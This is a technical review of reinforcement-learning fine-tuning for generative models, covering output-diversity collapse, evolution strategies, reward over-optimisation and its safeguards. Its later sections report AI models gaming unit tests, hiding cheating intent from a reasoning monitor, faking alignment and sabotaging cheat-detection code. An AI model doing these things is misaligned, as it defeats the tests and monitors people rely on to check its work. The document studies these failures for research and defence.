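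d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ · Aᵢ − pⱼ · Aⱼ

where A is the advantage. If both outputs are correct, they have the same positive advantage, so the more common one gains faster. Its lead then makes it gain faster still.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. The formula is right, but the exponential growth doesn't follow from it. If all correct answers have a reward of 1 and the model's success rate is s, the advantage of a correct answer is 1 − s, and the rate becomes

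(pᵢ − pⱼ) · (1 − s)

As the model improves, 1 − s approaches zero and the divergence slows. Solving the equations numerically for the five-output example, with one unit of time for each step at a learning rate of 1, gives:

| Success rate | Training time | Probability of y₂ relative to y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 15 | 5 |
| 99% | 100 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 800 | 95 |

The ratio reached 20 by time 100, but would have reached about 900 if it had kept growing at its initial rate. In the long run, it grows roughly as the two-thirds power of training time. Unequal rewards don't produce lasting exponential growth either. When one output is rewarded 1 and another 0, the ratio eventually grows only in proportion to time.

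The ratio keeps growing, though more slowly, and nothing in the plain objective reverses it. Most of the practical damage in this example would come early, since the ratio more than doubles before the model reaches 90% accuracy. On prompts that stay difficult, the advantage remains large, so the divergence continues at close to its original speed.

The cause is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Variety falls because the update follows the gradient with respect to the logits, which gives common outputs larger steps. An idealised update that multiplied the probability of every correct output by the same factor would raise expected reward without changing their probability ratios. A KL penalty pulls these ratios back toward the base model's, so collapse isn't inevitable when the objective includes one. In practice the penalty can fail because it acts only on outputs the model samples.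 Once a kind of output stops appearing, neither the reward nor the penalty provides any signal about it.

Of the three accounts, this one best explains collapse when the rewards are equal and the model can match its target. Dymetman's more capable toy model collapsed under those conditions. This account also fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training mainly on wrong samples preserved coverage better than training on right ones, since only the reward for right samples reinforces whichever correct answers happen to be common. All three causes may operate together in large language models.

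### Scaling rewards by rarity

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy from Sinha and colleagues, divides each output's reward by the fraction of the group that has the same outcome. Suppose a group of four contains y₂ twice, y₁ once and the wrong output y₄ once. Ordinary rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give each correct sample an advantage of 0.25, so y₂ gets twice as much total reinforcement as y₁. Scaling changes the rewards to 2, 2, 4 and 0. Their mean is 2, so the advantages are 0 for each copy of y₂, 2 for y₁ and −2 for y₄.

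With exact probabilities, this training converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so each correct output in the example has a probability of one third. In practice, the method sets a minimum for the estimated frequency so that rare outcomes don't get very large rewards.

The method needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same outcome. Two long proofs almost never match word for word, so if each distinct text were its own outcome, every frequency in a group would be the same and the scaling would have no effect. The rule could instead sort outputs by final result or by molecule, for instance, but variety within each outcome can still disappear. In a grid-world test, the method kept two equally rewarded destinations about equally common, but the paths to each still narrowed to a few.

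Sinha and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that repeated sampling recovered.

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

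These are large gains on tasks where the right kind of variety is easy to define, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% with groups of four to 43.9% with the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency. The main comparison uses that best combination.

The molecule results are harder to trust. Sinha and colleagues report that REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for chemistry, found only one molecule scoring above 0.80 on a task called ALL-AMIDE, while their own method found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and found 5,433. REINVENT needed 1,427 reward calls to find its first 100 in their experiment, but had not found 100 after 5,000 calls in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The large gain over REINVENT may therefore be largely due to an unusually weak baseline.

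### Coverage with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) score whole noisy models rather than reinforcing individual sampled outputs, so they avoid the simplest form of the frequency effect. Two studies from August 2026 found that ES preserves coverage better than policy gradients.

*Beyond the Best Guess* compared reinforcement learning with ES on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning usually scored higher with a single attempt per problem, but ES overtook it at about two attempts. The base model never overtook ES at any number of attempts tested, up to 128. The next table shows how many problems a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gained or lost relative to its base model.

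| | ES gained | ES lost | RL gained | RL lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

The comparison uses a public reinforcement learning model trained by other researchers, so differences in training set-up may account for part of the gap. The study also comes from Cognizant, whose laboratory revived ES for large language models.

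Ba and colleagues' comparison is more controlled because they trained both the ES and GRPO models themselves, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32 as percentages, and its last row is for the model trained on harder mathematics.

| | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
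| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

ES had the best pass@32 in every row, but its margin over the base model was small for three of the four models. For the last model, its lead over GRPO was equivalent to about one problem on AIME, which has 30 problems and counts for a quarter of the average. GRPO had the best pass@1 in every row, and ES slightly lowered pass@1 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

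ES may have reduced variety less because it also improved accuracy less. Comparing it with a GRPO model stopped early, at the same pass@1, would help test this. Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the Cognizant comparison ES also solved more new problems than reinforcement learning did.

Ba and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the better coverage. Suppose one noisy copy of a model solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. If each makes one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 91%, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model that succeeds half the time. Varied copies are therefore better at finding solutions than identical copies with the same average accuracy. But ES produces a single final model, which keeps this advantage only under further conditions that the experiments don't check directly.

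Training with ES for the first half and GRPO for the second gave mixed results. On the harder mathematics problems, this reached a pass@1 of 52.3%, keeping most of GRPO's accuracy, and a pass@32 of 79.2%, slightly above that of ES. With the Llama model trained on GSM8K, it reached a pass@32 of 76.5%, below GRPO's 77.0%.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A language model gives every text some positive probability, so the base model could in principle write any proof that the trained model writes. The useful question is therefore whether training adds solutions that the base model would not write in a realistic number of attempts.

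Kruszewski and colleagues think that reward training changes the probabilities of outputs the base model can already produce. They sampled 16 proofs of one theorem from each trained model and found that all the proofs were already likely under the base model. The model trained with GRPO produced the same proof all 16 times. A single theorem is weak evidence, particularly since it may have been easy for the base model.

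Better evidence for this view comes from experiments that improve results without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) repeatedly resamples parts of a base model's answer to favour answers that are more probable under the model. On several mathematics, science and programming tests, its accuracy was close to that of a GRPO-trained model and sometimes higher. The method uses no checker, so it works only where likely answers tend to be right. In the five-output example, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising would lower the success rate from 50% to 31%, because the two most likely outputs are wrong.

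Voting can also improve a base model's accuracy. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, taking the most common of enough answers made the base model more accurate than the model trained with reinforcement learning on two of three benchmarks. Sampling more answers from the base model can therefore provide much of the gain that reinforcement learning gives on a single attempt.

Other results suggest that training can help a model solve problems its base model cannot. *ProRL* (2025), which studied unusually long training runs, reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its base model even when both had many attempts, including on tasks where the base model always failed. The training covered many kinds of problems and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current one, which let the model move further from its starting point. Short runs on school mathematics may therefore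 be poor evidence of the limits of longer and broader training. The specification-writing model in *AuXSpec* also provides evidence that training can extend what a model can solve.

Chance alone can make a problem count as gained or lost. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If the same base model were tested twice, that problem would have a 20% chance of counting as gained and a 20% chance of counting as lost. Such errors should roughly balance, so they can't easily explain why reinforcement learning lost 106 problems and gained 52 in the Cognizant comparison, or why ES lost 24 and gained 84. But a problem counted as lost may still be solvable, just less often than before.

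Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. Current systems can do much more. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in discrete geometry with an arrangement of points that no mathematician had found, so a trained model can produce solutions that were not in its training data. This doesn't settle whether reward training supplied the ability, because the result also depended on pretraining and on a search through many candidate proofs. A fair test would give the system's base model the same search.

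## When a higher score stops meaning better output

A reward usually stands for something that is harder to measure. A company that wants helpful answers might train on a network's prediction of what people prefer, and one that wants working software might train on whether a set of tests passes. At first, the score matches the quality of most outputs. Training then shifts the generator toward whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. Over-optimisation begins when the measured reward keeps rising but the quality it stands for stops improving. When a model gets its reward through a particular trick, people usually call it reward hacking.

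Random errors in the score don't necessarily make quality fall as the score rises. Suppose the measured score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Half of the apparent gain is error, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average. If a few of the errors are enormous, however, the highest scores can come mostly from those errors, and the expected quality of those outputs then falls back toward the average.

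Quality can also fall when the score errs consistently in one direction on outputs unlike the data used to build it. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the generator then writes answers far longer than people want. The straight line fitted to image scores failed in the same way once the generator produced images outside the range of the data used to fit the line.

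### Measuring it with a stand-in for people

Measuring how the reward score and true quality diverge requires judging many outputs at many stages of training, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

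The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted it well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

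Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It falls back to zero at a KL of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. Compute therefore limits how far selection can lower the gold score. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from an already altered model.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

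The gold model and its smaller copies share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that a human rater would catch. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want. For both reasons, over-optimisation could be worse in practice.

### Newer results for learned rewards

The curve that fits reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but didn't eliminate overoptimization, so length was only one of the features that training exploited.

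Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the base model can't raise the ceiling. The useful budget therefore grows by about 0.69 each time the data doubles, which is also roughly what best-of-n spends when n doubles.

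An experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons tested how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of data, M. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, while a linear dependence on M explained only 57.1%. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results barely distinguish it from its square root. The experiment reweighted or selected from existing answers and didn't train a generator, which could produce outputs that no fixed pool contains.

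Current systems often use a language model as the judge, and these judges have the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with online DPO on verdicts from judges of various sizes. They rated the stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge, using Elo ratings, which summarise head-to-head comparisons. When one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering supplied the training verdicts, the story-writing model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the model at its peak would beat its final version about 85% of the time.

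On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing models trained with immediate judges reached higher peak ratings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, which complicates the comparison. The gold judge itself answers immediately, so it may miss the same flaws as other immediate judges, and a limited check with another learned judge was inconclusive. The experiment still gives a good reason to distrust accuracy on a fixed test set as a guide to which judge will work well in training.

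*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards built from checklists. For each medical or scientific question, a judge decides which items on a list the answer satisfies, and GRPO trains a 7-billion-parameter model on the weighted total. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked whether the trained model deserved credit for the items it had just begun to get credit for. The table shows how often all three judged the credit undeserved.

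| | Weak judge, GPT-4o-mini | Strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science questions | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench, an outside medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain | Still improving at the end, 0.316 |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. A typical error was to give credit for an item with two requirements when the answer met only one. Undeserved credit in the medical runs rose by about as much when the generator was larger, at 14 or 32 billion parameters.

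### Unit tests and other programs

A program that checks answers can still accept wrong ones, even though it has no learned preferences to exploit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts to repair software, taken from the training data of a 32-billion-parameter coding model. In 19.4% of them, the repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report.

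Rewarding wrong outputs matters most on hard problems, where correct outputs are rare. Suppose a model fixes a bug properly 1% of the time, and 4% of the time writes a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug. Then 80% of the rewarded patches are wrong, and imitating them mostly teaches the model to pass tests. If the model fixes an easier bug properly 60% of the time and still writes these false fixes 4% of the time, only about 6% of the rewarded patches are wrong.

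Laboratories increasingly address this by using language models to write more tests. In the same audit, 61.9% of the new model-written tests failed on the correct fix. Using such tests without first checking them against a known correct fix would penalize correct work.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares flawed checkers with an exact one. It uses tasks in which a program can fully check both the final result and the steps taken, then corrupts one stage of the checking at a time. One over-lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repeated run, significantly in most, and a second lenient checker of a different design did more damage. This is expected, because training reinforces bad answers that are wrongly accepted, whereas wrongly rejecting a good answer only wastes a sample.

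Many checkers combine fixed rules with a language model that acts as a judge. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that its developers used their own checker as a reward and the agent learned to exploit it. On search tasks, the agent put increasingly complex code into the message it was supposed to write, and the judge then accepted wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on writing style, which they could do because the exploit was obvious once someone read the outputs.

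### Whether the optimiser matters

Two methods can exploit the same reward to different degrees. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and quality began to decline at a higher KL. The methods differed much less when compared at equal measured reward instead of equal KL, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

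In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES), which perturb a model's parameters, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer briefly. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and a short, correct reference answer. If the reference answer to "Name one primary color" were "Red", any three characters would earn full marks.

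With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes exploited this loophole by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. ES never did, although it had no KL penalty. The table gives averages over four runs per setting, excluding runs that produced nonsense.

| | KL coefficient | Reward | KL from the original model | Nonsense in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | Yes |
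| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | No |
| ES, smaller noise | None | 0.889 | 0.27 | No |
| ES, larger noise | None | 0.919 | 0.81 | No |

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, GRPO samples every token, so it can happen to produce a symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it, whereas the noisy models in ES always choose their most probable tokens. Second, ES maximises the average reward of many noisy models, so it gains little from a trick that stops working after a small change in the parameters. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

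The experiment is also small, with one model and one task. Even if ES produced nonsense in 30% of runs, eight clean runs in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The KL comparison is unreliable too. The surviving GRPO runs without a penalty ended about as close to the original model as ES with larger noise did, and runs with a penalty ended further away, although the penalty is meant to keep them close. With standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.2, four runs aren't enough to establish such differences. A more convincing test would use a loophole that the original model already exploits occasionally, since averaging over noisy copies offers little protection against a loophole that most of them can exploit.

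The evidence that the optimiser affects side effects is better for images. McAllister and colleagues trained the same generator on the same rewards, without a KL penalty, using Flow-GRPO and their own method, which compares pairs of images. In long runs, Flow-GRPO's pictures drifted in style and sometimes developed grid patterns, which the other method never produced. They attribute this to noise in Flow-GRPO's updates, which moves the generator in directions that barely affect the reward. ES drifts even more in such directions, so noise alone can't explain both results. When the two methods had reached the same reward, variety had fallen by about the same amount, which suggests that the reward caused that loss.

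When Wang and colleagues compared direct backpropagation with RWTD, they also tracked four scores besides HPSv2 and GenEval.

| | Before | Direct backpropagation | RWTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, the training reward | 30.31 | 37.02 | 32.45 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.57 | 7.25 | 6.80 |
| ImageReward | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| PickScore | 22.75 | 22.76 | 23.04 |
| CLIP, match between image and prompt | 0.275 | 0.257 | 0.276 |
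| GenEval, correct objects and positions | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Direct backpropagation also made the pictures heavily stylised. Judged only by the aesthetic score and ImageReward, the training would have seemed to go well. Both are learned models of taste, as HPSv2 is, and probably give high scores to some of the same features.

### Equal rewards for honest and disguised solutions

A reward can't separate a good output from a bad one if it gives both the same score. Suppose one program sorts any list, while another checks for the lists in the tests and returns stored answers. If both pass, both get a reward of 1 and the same advantage, so a policy gradient reinforces whichever the model happens to write. Training the model to match a reward-tilted distribution doesn't help either, because equal rewards leave the two programs in the same proportion as in the base model.

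More tests catch some disguised programs, but those that still pass get the same score as genuine ones. To tell them apart, a developer needs other information, such as tests the model can't see, a log of which files it opened, or its written reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is informative only as long as training doesn't reward or penalize it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model trained on programming tasks had learned to make tests pass without doing the work, for instance by ending the program before the tests could fail. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, so a second model that read the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed cheating, which made the reasoning another scored output. The model cheated less at first, but with enough training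 it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on tests can start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and sometimes sabotaged code meant for detecting cheating.

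Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Saying in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better. The model still exploited them, but its wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This suggests that exploiting the tests caused wider misbehaviour when it meant breaking the rules, because the model then became more of a rule-breaker in general.

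The documents made cheating more likely, so the experiment shows that the spread is possible but provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* treats this result as a reason to check the tests before paying for a training run.

### What safeguards can prevent

A KL penalty works best against outputs that the base model would almost never write. If the base model gives a nonsense answer with a probability of one in a billion, a model that always gives that answer receives a penalty of about 21 times the KL coefficient. In the brevity experiment, coefficients of 0.0167 and above prevented nonsense.

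A plausible trick incurs a much smaller penalty. For the bug that the model fixes properly 1% of the time and fakes 4% of the time, the penalty is 3.2 times the coefficient for always faking the fix and 4.6 times for always fixing it properly. The penalty favours the fake here because KL measures only how far the model has moved, regardless of whether it has improved.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty gave no benefit over stopping training earlier. It raised the measured reward at a given KL but didn't change the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

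For images, Passaro and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty did little to preserve diversity. They measured each generator's diversity when it reached 0.95 on GenEval, and compared it with the original model's 0.302. Raising the KL coefficient from 1 to 3 increased diversity only from 0.163 to 0.184, and with a coefficient of 4 the generator never reached 0.95. Rewarding each image for differing from others in its group gave a diversity of 0.218. They also point out that quality scores don't reflect the loss of diversity, because a generator that draws the same good picture every time gets a good score for each copy.

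Early stopping can avoid the decline if there is a way to tell when quality has peaked. The training reward doesn't show this, since it was highest at or near the end of every run that Mahmoud and colleagues tried. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the signal is how much less probable those answers become when the checklist is removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns the checklist's requirements. In four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel of frontier models gave its highest score. Stopping there keeps the best model of the run, but it doesn't provide the further improvement that a better reward would have allowed.

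Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs moves the peak instead. If a run covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning gives

gold score = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69 · β · d, and getting the same gain again takes four stages in total. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

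An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If three models give an odd answer 5, 5 and −1, using the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. If all three learned from the same data that long answers are good, they all give a long answer 5 and the ensemble offers no protection. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

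A judge not used in training can reveal that a higher reward no longer means better output, provided it doesn't share the reward's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found a case where even strong judges missed the problem. After training with a strong judge that scored answers against a checklist, frontier models using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but frontier models without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the checklist rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Replacing the judge couldn't have fixed this, because the checklist didn't cover accuracy, concision or relevance.

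Developers can also plant a loophole in an agent's environment and count how often the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) puts agents in text games with a simulated file system that contains a hidden solution file, and a program flags any agent that opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to command-line tasks. The count is exact and doesn't rely on a person or a model to recognise cheating in a transcript, but it leaves out any other loopholes the agent may use.
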